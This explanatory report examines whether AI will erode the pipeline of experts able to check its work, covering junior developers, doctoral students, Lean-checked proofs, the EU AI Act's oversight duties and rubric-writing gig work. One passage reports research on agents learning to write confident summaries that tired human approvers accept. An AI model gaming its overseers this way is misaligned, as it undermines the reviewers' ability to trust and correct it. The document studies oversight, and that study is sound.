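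Employers could require trainees to stay for several years, but this would weaken their bargaining power and stop them from moving to companies that could use their skills better. A government could instead tax all employers and give the money to those that train juniors. Britain already charges large employers 0.5% of their payroll to fund apprenticeships. At that rate, a firm with 250 developers earning $200,000 each would pay $250,000 a year, enough to train two or three juniors in the example above. If 5% of its developers left each year, it would lose 12 or 13, so a levy on software firms would probably have to be higher.

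### Will reviewers need to have written code?

Future reviewers may need different skills from those that writing code taught. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect developers to become more like managers of agents, with less need to remember a language's exact rules and more need to design systems and criticise the results. The earlier example of translated COBOL programs supports this view, since a reviewer could spot a wrong payment without knowing COBOL.

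A similar change has happened before. Early programmers wrote a computer's detailed instructions themselves, but most programmers now write in a higher-level language and use a program called a compiler to produce those instructions. Few ever read what the compiler produces, and software has not suffered much as a result. But a programming language has precise rules, so people can test a compiler against those rules. A request to an agent in plain English can have several meanings, so somebody has to check that the agent chose the right one.

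It is also unclear how people would learn to criticise a design if they had never built anything. *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) argues that students still need a strong grasp of computing to supervise AI, and that they used to develop and demonstrate that grasp by writing code. They now get less of that practice.

A company could test whether beginners need practice writing code. It could randomly assign some recruits to learn mainly by writing code and others mainly by reviewing agents' code, then compare the two groups after two years with a planted-error test like Gan and Gan's. In the meantime, employers could have juniors write some of their code by hand. Participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial who did so took only about two minutes longer than those who used AI, though the difference would be much greater with today's agents.

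## Science: doctoral students and the refereeing of AI-produced results

Doctoral students have much the same place in science as junior developers have in a software team. They run experiments, write analysis code and work through calculations for their supervisors' papers. Some will later run laboratories or referee papers, which means advising a journal or conference on whether to publish them. An American doctorate usually takes five or six years, often followed by several more as a postdoctoral researcher. Most students who started in 2026 will therefore not run a laboratory before the second half of the 2030s, although many will referee papers sooner.

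### A supervisor's reason to take a student

Suppose a theoretical physicist needs a calculation that an expert could finish in a day. A new student might take three weeks and need six hours of her help. The physicist used to accept this because she got her calculation and the student learned to do the next one faster. If AI can do the calculation for a few dollars, she no longer needs the student's answer, and her six hours of help would serve only to teach the student.

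AI can now do many such calculations. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, asked colleagues for problems they had solved but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that each problem takes a leading physicist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for less than $3 each, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics. Some of its answers differed from the official ones, and several of the physicists then found small mistakes in their own work.

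Raju is not taking new doctoral students for now. Huxiu reports this alongside students' worries about their prospects, so his reason may be more to spare applicants a bad career choice than to save his own time. He is only one supervisor, and he could change his mind.

Other supervisors have reasons to keep taking students. Universities expect professors to train them, some students bring their own funding, and many mathematics departments need doctoral students to teach undergraduates. A student who can direct AI agents may also do more research than students could before.

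AI can take over the parts of a project that suit a beginner. In *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a team of mathematicians disclosed that they had developed the main ideas themselves and used AI to prove seven technical lemmas and propositions, which are intermediate steps toward the main theorem. They reviewed each proof before including it. A supervisor might once have given a few of those lemmas to a student, who would have learned the field's methods by proving them. The team also found ChatGPT extremely helpful for discussing existing tools in geometry, and a student could learn from such conversations too.

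### Fewer places, but mostly for lack of money

American universities cut doctoral admissions in 2025, mainly because of money. UMass Chan Medical School withdrew its offers to new biomedical students that spring, citing uncertainty about federal research funding. The National Science Foundation awarded 1,000 graduate fellowships in April, about half the usual number, and added 500 in June. In October the Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard would cut doctoral places in the sciences by more than 75% for two years. The university was in a dispute with the government over its grants and faced a higher tax on its endowment.

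AI is unlikely to have caused these cuts, because the models of 2025 could do much less of a student's research than later models. In the spring of 2026, a leading model still needed hints to solve the first problem Raju gave it. By then, universities had chosen most of the students who would start that autumn. The students who start in 2027 will be the first chosen by supervisors who know what the models of late 2026 can do.

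Money will still be short in 2027, so a fall in total admissions would not show that AI was the cause. A better test would compare departments within one university. If theoretical physics, where AI can do much of a student's work, cut its intake far more than field ecology did under the same budget pressure, AI would be a more likely cause. Researchers would also need to allow for changes in the number of applicants, since students may avoid a field they expect AI to take over.

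If a whole field cut its intake by 75% for two years, the number of seniors in the worked example would fall from 1,000 to about 927 by year 10. A cut at one university does much less damage, because some of the students it turns away will train elsewhere.

### Should students still do the calculations?

Many physicists value long calculations because they train judgement as well as producing answers. A student who has worked through dozens of them may notice that a result is far too large before finding the mistake. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, argues that the hardest part of physics is deciding which calculation matters. In 1983, for example, Robert Laughlin could not directly calculate how a vast number of interacting electrons behave, so he guessed a formula with the right symmetry and limiting behaviour. He later won a Nobel Prize for it.

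In *The Invariants of Physics Research* (2026), Iulia Georgescu names four lasting elements of a physicist's work: free play, deep craft, social interaction and the search for questions. She thinks all four need experience, community and time, and that the pursuit of understanding matters as much as the result. If she is right, a department could have good reason to keep students on work that AI does faster. But the value of the pursuit is a weak argument to give a funding agency that wants a new battery, and it doesn't show how many calculations a student needs to do.

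There is also a case for letting students hand over calculations to AI. Physicists did this before with computer algebra programs, which took over integrals they had once done by hand. Huxiu suggests that easier calculation could lead physicists back to thought experiments and collaboration in large teams. A student who could test ten ideas in a week might learn to choose good ones sooner than a student who spent the year on one. The comparison with computer algebra is imperfect, though, because those programs carry out a step the user has chosen, whereas an AI agent may choose the steps as well.

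Graduate researchers are already useful as checkers. Leading models scored only 32% and 47% on two popular tests of advanced physics. When Sous and colleagues had Yale faculty and graduate researchers audit such tests, they found that many of the failures were due to flaws in the tests and that the best models were close to the maximum score. But the auditors, like the radiologists in the Swedish trial, had learned their field largely without today's AI.

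### Referees with more papers to read

At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, reviewers assess individual papers, and area chairs weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose by 59.8% between the 2024 and 2025 conferences. ICLR required authors to review for the first time in 2025, and the number of reviewers more than doubled, so submissions per reviewer fell by more than a fifth. The requirement did not cover area chairs. Their number grew by only 31.9%, and their average load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1.

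Much of this growth probably came from the popularity of machine learning, since authors wrote those papers in 2023 and 2024. The link to AI is more plausible in high-energy theoretical physics, where Huxiu reports that new papers on the main preprint server rose by about 30% in a year. The annual increase had never exceeded 8% in the previous 20 years.

Some referees are already skipping basic checks. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, cites a report that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions examined. Each had passed three to five reviewers. As with the invented cases in legal briefs, this suggests a lack of time or care more than a lack of skill.

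Cao gives a simple condition for when careful refereeing is worth the cost:

ability to tell good work from bad × difference in value ≥ cost of checking

In Cao's model, "good" work comes from long human learning, but the same reasoning applies to correctness. Suppose a good paper is worth $1,000 more to a journal than a bad one, and a careful check costs $600. If referees' ability is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the check is worth $800 and the journal should pay for it. If AI makes bad papers look better and the referees' ability drops to 0.5, the check is worth only $500, less than it costs. A shortage of experts can have the same effect by raising the price of a check to $900, much as in Catalini and colleagues' model.

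STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors do more of the work. Its 2027 program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference therefore requires a video in which an author explains the paper. It also publishes the submissions with their authors' names and limits each author to five. Even so, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous meetings.

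If each video lasts ten minutes, the committee could watch all of them in about 280 hours, far less time than reading the papers would take. But an author can rehearse an explanation that AI has written. A short live interview, with questions like those software mentors ask newcomers, would be harder to fake but would take more of the committee's time.

AI can do some refereeing too, and STOC allows it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI checker that found a significant mistake in each of 11 mathematics papers from OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The papers' main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, three AI reviews of a repaired proof found nothing wrong, and OSVerify then found an error that broke it. An AI referee this good could save people many hours of looking for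 errors. But if another checker may still find a fatal flaw, one checker's failure to find any is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematics is a hard test for the argument's third premise, that checking AI output requires skill people gain by doing the work. In the programming language Lean, a user can write a mathematical statement and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This check doesn't require taste or experience, and fatigue doesn't affect it.

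On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he made with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to read one.

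Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the code proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

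Only the first of these four checks relied on people who understood the mathematics, and they had done their part beforehand. The other three needed computing power and technical skill. So the third premise is false for checking the steps of a proof, as long as someone has translated the whole proof into Lean.

The first check can fail in two ways. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example of one using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but leaves out "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This kind of mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure to prove it will attract attention.

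A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately faulty version that exploits how Lean subtracts natural numbers. Lean gives zero when the answer would be negative. The faulty version requires two primes whose sum minus the target is zero, so 3 and 3 work for a target of 20, because Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as zero. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks, but it did not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

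A mathematician who knows Lean could spot either mistake in a minute, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones. He says the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

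People must also check that the Lean code covers the result announced. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily be misled.

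### Five physicists and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory shows how much expertise the first check can require. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists have used versions of it since 1954. But nobody had proved that the quantum theory could be defined with mathematical rigour in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Proving this is the first half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had done it.

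The company had given the proof to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who recruited four colleagues to help check it. One was Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem's official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten. Another, Michael Douglas, had followed progress on the problem for 20 years. The other two, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov, are mathematically skilled physicists, but the physics blogger at 4 gravitons knows of no direct work by either on the problem (*Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026).

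Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the committee accepted the Lean version about 17 days after the announcement, when the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. The Riemann hypothesis had taken a day because its statement was short and already in Mathlib. For Yang–Mills, the committee had to compare the definitions and statements in the code with those physicists and mathematicians normally use.

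They found a gap in the formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. For example, a theory of particles that never affect one another can satisfy the general axioms of quantum field theory, but it is not a theory of nuclear forces, so a good test has to exclude it. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

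The kernel could not have found this gap, because the weaker theorem was also true. Another AI system might have found it if asked whether the theorem was strong enough. But the answer depends on what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, which Jaffe and Douglas know from decades of work on the problem. This supports the third premise, but only for a handful of people rather than a whole profession.

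Few people had the necessary expertise before AI entered the field. According to 4 gravitons, most physicists did not know enough mathematics to work on the problem, and most mathematicians did not know enough physics. The problem also seemed too difficult and not urgent enough to build a career on. Gross and Jaffe are both in their eighties. AI makes it easier to attempt such problems without years of preparation, so there may be more proofs to check and fewer people qualified to succeed the current committee.

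People also had to judge the result's value, because a computer can confirm that a theorem is true without showing whether anyone should spend the next five years building on it. Physicists already had approximations and simulations that worked well, so few doubted the theory. The proof gives them a rigorous foundation, which could help to settle disputes in unusual cases, according to 4 gravitons, but it will not change most predictions. The second half of the prize problem, which asks why the theory's lightest particles have mass, is still open.

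Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work it relied on. AI can help search for that work, but someone who knows the field may recognise an idea even when the notation has changed. Credit also affects training, because a student who spends three years on a method that later appears uncredited in an AI proof may lose the recognition she needs for her next job. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) raised similar questions about authorship after OpenAI solved a different prize problem.

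Critics objected that the committee was keeping the proof from everyone else while it worked. On 25 November the committee released all the material it still held and marked it as unassessed. It still favours a short delay before publication, but thinks physicists should agree on the rules. Publishing at once lets hundreds of people look for mistakes, although it also lets a faulty claim spread before the few who understand it have finished reading.

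Someone also has to explain these proofs. Mathematicians can accept the Riemann hypothesis without understanding Alpöge's 17 million lines, but they need to understand the ideas to use them elsewhere. Extracting those ideas could be a good project for doctoral students, since a student who simplified one part of the argument would learn a lot and produce something useful. AI may soon do this well too, and supervisors would then face the same choice between getting a quick answer and training someone.

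### Laboratories, where no program can certify the result

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In 2011 physicists in the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, which are tiny particles, had travelled from CERN to a detector in Italy in about 60 billionths of a second less than light would have taken. The main cause of the error was a loose fibre-optic cable, which referees could not have found by checking the equations.

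Most laboratory errors are less famous, such as when a supplier changes an ingredient, someone mislabels a tray of samples, or cells from one culture contaminate another. A referee sees only the paper and perhaps the data, so the best chance to catch such mistakes comes earlier, when someone in the laboratory, often a doctoral student, notices that the cells look odd. Much of what the student knows about healthy cells is tacit.

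In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the computer scientist Ross King judges that people are still better than AI in physical grounding and tacit experimental understanding. King built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and its successor Eve, which searched for drugs. In newer "self-driving" laboratories, AI chooses experiments, robots perform them and the results determine what to try next.

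King expects, with good reason, that such laboratories will make science more reproducible. A robot can record every temperature and volume, whereas a tired student may forget to write one down. But he also warns that AI scientists could "automate error". A robot that uses a contaminated ingredient in 1,000 experiments may produce 1,000 consistent but wrong results. Repeating the experiment on the same robot would only make the mistake more convincing.

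Research that uses existing data has a similar weakness. Cao cites a study of papers that each look for a link between one factor and one health outcome in NHANES, a large American health survey. The number of these papers published rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 100 factors with no real effect should expect about five apparent links. Software can check the arithmetic in each paper, but a referee who sees only one of those five links cannot tell how many other tests the researcher ran.

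AI may give laboratory supervisors more reason to take students, at least for a while. A model can suggest hundreds of experiments overnight, and most laboratories don't have the robots to perform them, so students would be needed to do the work. Students would keep working with real samples, but they could also end up following an AI system's instructions without learning why it chose the experiments.

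A laboratory with robots could train students by having them repeat a sample of its experiments by hand, using ingredients from a different supplier. If it ran 1,000 experiments a month and students repeated 20 of them, they would practise the methods and might catch an error that the robot could not. They would be unlikely to catch a rare fault. If a fault affected ten of the 1,000 experiments, a random sample of 20 would include an affected one only about 18% of the time. But students would probably detect a contaminated ingredient that affected every experiment within their first few repeats.

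## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to appoint competent overseers

A laboratory or law firm can mostly decide for itself how many people it needs who can check AI's work. But the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, will soon require organisations that use AI for certain important decisions to appoint competent people to oversee it. The Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess claims for public benefits or analyse medical scans. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports an official estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

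### What the Act requires

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the rule on human oversight, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

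For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the Act covered legal drafting at a private firm, the junior lawyer who had never studied pensions law could not lawfully oversee an AI system that drafts pensions clauses. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Otherwise they may organise their staff and resources as they like.

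### What changed in July 2026

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems have not changed.

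These delays are short compared with the time it takes to train an expert. Someone who needs five years to become competent had to start by 2 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, to be ready on 2 December 2027.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which concerns AI literacy, the basic knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The article covers all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had enough of this knowledge. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. One reason the European Union gave for the change was the burden on smaller companies.

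The weaker Article 4 matters less for high-risk systems because the Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, which still require competent overseers, and because AI literacy is only a small part of that competence. A benefits officer may know that language models invent facts but not know whether a claimant with epilepsy qualifies for a payment.

### How would anyone know that an overseer is competent?

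Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would be competent if an automated component became unavailable. The Act also does not make anyone responsible for training their successors. While the law was in preparation, the European Parliament noted in an opinion, quoted by Laux and Ruschemeier, that people working with AI could miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills, but the final text does not include this warning.

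Even the rule about automation bias will be hard to enforce. Article 14 puts the duty on the provider, but bias also depends on an overseer's workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias. They also worry that providers will only display a warning.

Awareness is a state of mind, and nobody can tell from one wrong approval whether an overseer deferred to the machine or misjudged the case. Expert witnesses could look for patterns in the records. For example, an officer who approved 200 claims in ten minutes spent an average of three seconds on each and can hardly have read them. But for many decisions, such as which of 50 applicants to hire, nobody knows what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the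 latest research on how people work with AI, to give providers and deployers firmer guidance.

Competence should be easier to prove than awareness, at least for tasks with right answers. An inspector could give a benefits officer 100 old claims that experts have already settled and count the mistakes. The Act doesn't require such a test, but the Commission has to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26 and could recommend one there without a new law.

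### Staffing a benefits office in 2035

Suppose a public office decides 40,000 disability claims a year. In 2028 it starts using AI to assess them, keeps its ten most experienced officers as overseers and stops hiring trainees. If one in ten of these officers leaves each year, eight remain in 2030, the latest deadline for public authorities to comply. All eight are competent, so the office can probably satisfy an inspector then, but by 2035 fewer than five are left.

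To get back to ten officers, the office needs at least five more. If an officer takes five years to train and half of all trainees drop out, it should have hired ten trainees in 2030, when it was barely short of staff. In 2035 it can try to recruit from other offices, but they may have stopped training at the same time. It could switch the AI off, but would then need dozens of officers to decide claims by hand. The easiest option would be to send a clerk on a two-day course and appoint her as an overseer. That would probably break the law, but without a definition of competence, the breach might go unproven until claimants had lost money.

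Giving the ten trainees enough practice would not have taken much of the office's work away from AI. If each had to decide 500 claims unaided over five years, together they would have needed 1,000 claims a year, or 2.5% of the total. At two hours a claim, that is about one full-time job. Employing all ten would have cost far more. At €40,000 a year each, their salaries would have come to €2 million over five years, less the value of any other work they did.

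A hospital is in a better position because the doctors who oversee its scan-reading AI in 2035 will come from training programmes that hospitals run anyway. But its newest doctors may still have read too few scans without AI.

### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

Human oversight might not protect anyone even if every post is filled. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that "meaningful" usually implied a person who could disagree with the algorithm, understood how it worked and did not rely on it too much,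 which is close to what Article 14 now requires.

Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. The power to override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. American judges were more willing than the police to reject an algorithm's advice, but they often did so to detain defendants it had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

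Green also argues that oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. An agency can similarly answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Green would instead require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and evidence and a democratic process had approved them.

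This seriously challenges the idea that the world needs more trained checkers, because if experienced judges oversee an algorithm badly, training more of them will not help. But much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that nobody can check at the time. A judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. Radiologists looking for a bleed and benefits officers applying a written rule can more often find out whether they were right and learn from it. Green also cites an exception, a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His proposal would need experts too, because an agency cannot show that its overseers catch errors unless somebody can recognise those they miss.

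### Two replies about how to make oversight work

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They want organisations to assign oversight deliberately, train the people who do it and judge it by whether it reduces harm. They also want several layers of oversight. When a hospital uses AI to detect bleeding on head scans, for example, a radiologist can correct one patient's report, a developer can watch for declining accuracy over thousands of patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the system retrained.

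Layers of oversight answer part of Green's objection. Even if a caseworker cannot tell that one risk score is wrong, their organisation might notice after six months that the scores have been too high for single mothers. Gaube and colleagues tried a planning template based on these ideas in four fields. In hiring, it revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. But they have not shown that organisations using the template catch more errors. They also recognise that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They call for investment in training but do not say how much society should spend on it.

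Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic. They argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who has to approve hundreds of an agent's steps gets tired, loses practice at the work itself and stops asking questions. The agent may then get worse too, because if its developer treats each approval as a sign of success and trains the agent on it, the agent can learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

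Some of their remedies have already been proposed for doctors and other reviewers, such as having people form a view before seeing the AI's, work regularly without AI and check work that contains planted errors. Anyone who missed a planted error would take a break, switch tasks or retrain. Nobody would approve output they stood to gain from. Employers could also track whether staff review faster as the work gets harder, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of surveillance and that people may learn to game the measure.

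Mitchell and colleagues' slogan is stronger than the evidence for it. Decades of research support the claim that people tire of monitoring and defer to machines. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is thinner, as the colonoscopy studies showed, and they add mainly users' own reports and early research on brain activity in people writing essays with AI. They have a good answer to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine gives its user a page to read, while an agent asks for permission to act and may already be several steps into a plan. Most of their remedies are worth trying before the question is settled, and planted errors would help settle it.

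### Could the duty pay for training?

A legal duty might create enough demand to fund the training of new experts. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm that finds checking too expensive can use AI's output unchecked. Article 26 removes that option for high-risk systems, so a shortage of overseers should push up their pay and attract people into training. The requirement for a doctor's final reading helped keep American radiologists in demand, but public money paid for much of their training.

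The AI Act creates demand for people who are already competent, and companies would rather hire them than train them. The Act also sets no minimum number of overseers. A bank could appoint one person to oversee 10,000 loan decisions a day, which would leave less than three seconds for each. An inspector might object that the person lacked "the necessary support", but the Act gives no figure to cite.

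Fines may do little to encourage training. If a company can save €2 million by not training successors, and faces a 5% chance of a €10 million fine for appointing unqualified overseers, the expected fine is only €500,000. The duty is therefore likely to make companies fund training only if authorities test overseers often enough to make a fine probable, or if the rules specify how many trainees a deployer must have.

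### Nuclear operators and airline pilots

American rules for nuclear reactors and airliners are more specific about keeping skills up. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, about 11% of a full-time job, to stay on active status. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an annual operating test and practises certain emergencies each year, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

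Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they handled a manual approach. The study did not assign pilots to fly more or less, so other differences between them might explain part of the result.

Counting landings is an incomplete measure, because a pilot can meet the requirement and still use the autopilot for most of the flying in between. Simulator research has also found that pilots who rely on automation keep their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flying requires. Checking AI work is almost entirely thinking, so a rule that only counted hours could miss the skill most likely to fade.

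In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flying. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether airlines had followed its advice.

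### What could carry over to AI

An overseer in the benefits office could decide claims without AI for 60 hours a quarter, the same time a reactor operator spends on the minimum number of shifts. For ten overseers, this would add up to slightly more than one full-time job, but the office could still use their decisions. The Polish colonoscopy study suggested that practice without feedback may not be enough, so overseers could then compare their decisions with the AI's and investigate every disagreement.

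An annual test without AI would transfer well too. It could include planted errors and unusual cases, much as reactor operators rehearse emergencies. Anyone who failed could work under supervision until they passed. The results would give inspectors direct evidence of competence, so they wouldn't have to infer it from job titles and course certificates.

To avoid the FAA's problem, deployers would have to record how much unaided work each overseer does. Article 26 already requires them to keep an AI system's automatic logs for at least six months, but those logs would not cover claims that officers decided without the system. The six-month minimum is also too short to compare one annual test with the next.

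Other features would be harder to copy. Reactor operators and airline pilots have well-defined jobs, good simulators and a national regulator that knows the work. Recruiters, teachers, lenders and border guards use high-risk AI, and no single number of hours would suit them all. Professional bodies would probably have to set the minimum for each field.

Recent-practice rules also don't produce new experts. Airlines have a steady supply of future captains partly because an airliner needs two pilots, and one of them can be less experienced. The AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification doesn't create such a junior post, because both people must already be competent. A different rule could require a second person to decide a sample of benefit claims independently, and allow that person to be a trainee whose answers an overseer corrects. A sample of 1,000 claims a year would give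 the ten trainees in the example all the practice they needed.

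## The market for experts who train and grade AI models

The EU will soon require some organisations to appoint people who can check AI's work. AI developers already hire such people, though no law requires it, at advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer. The developers want a record of the experts' judgement to train and test their models. The work gives experts a new source of income but could also help AI to replace them, and it may affect how the next generation learns.

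### From a lawyer's problem to a trained model

Models became good at programming partly because a computer can run code and immediately check whether it works. No program can determine whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Developers have therefore paid billions of dollars to professionals who can write down what good work in their field looks like, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine.

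Suppose a property lawyer takes on one of these tasks. She first writes a problem, called a prompt, about a café owner who can end her lease after three years if she gives six months' written notice, but who emailed the landlord only five months before the date. What should the owner do? The lawyer then writes an ideal answer and a scoring guide, called a rubric. She gives four points for noticing that the notice was late, three for checking whether the lease allows notice by email and three for suggesting that the owner ask the landlord to accept it anyway. She deducts five points if the answer invents a legal rule. A second lawyer checks the task for mistakes.

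If a model's answer points out that the notice was late and suggests approaching the landlord but doesn't mention the email, it scores seven out of ten.

The developer can use the task for training or for testing. In training, the model attempts the problem many times, and the developer's software adjusts it to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, a method called reinforcement learning. In testing, or evaluation, the score only measures how good the model is. The developer has to keep test problems out of the training data, because a model that had practised on the café problem could get full marks while knowing little about leases. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam.

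Once the lawyer has written the rubric, an AI system can apply it. If the task took her four hours at $150 an hour, it cost $600. Paying her to grade 1,000 attempts, at ten minutes each, would cost another $25,000. Developers therefore have a strong reason to have people write the rubrics and AI do most of the grading, although an AI grader can misapply a rubric. People still grade some qualities directly. On one Mercor project, contractors judged whether a chatbot's tone suited its users, many of whom seemed to be practising their English.

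### The firms and their contractors

Most developers find experts through specialist companies. Mercor, one of the largest, began in 2023 as a recruitment service for software engineers and changed its business when AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce training data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced that investors had valued it at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Advisor Perspectives gives valuations of $25 billion for Surge AI and $2.2 billion for Turing. Snorkel AI's valuation reached $3.5 billion in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). Scale AI claims to have 700,000 graduates, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*.

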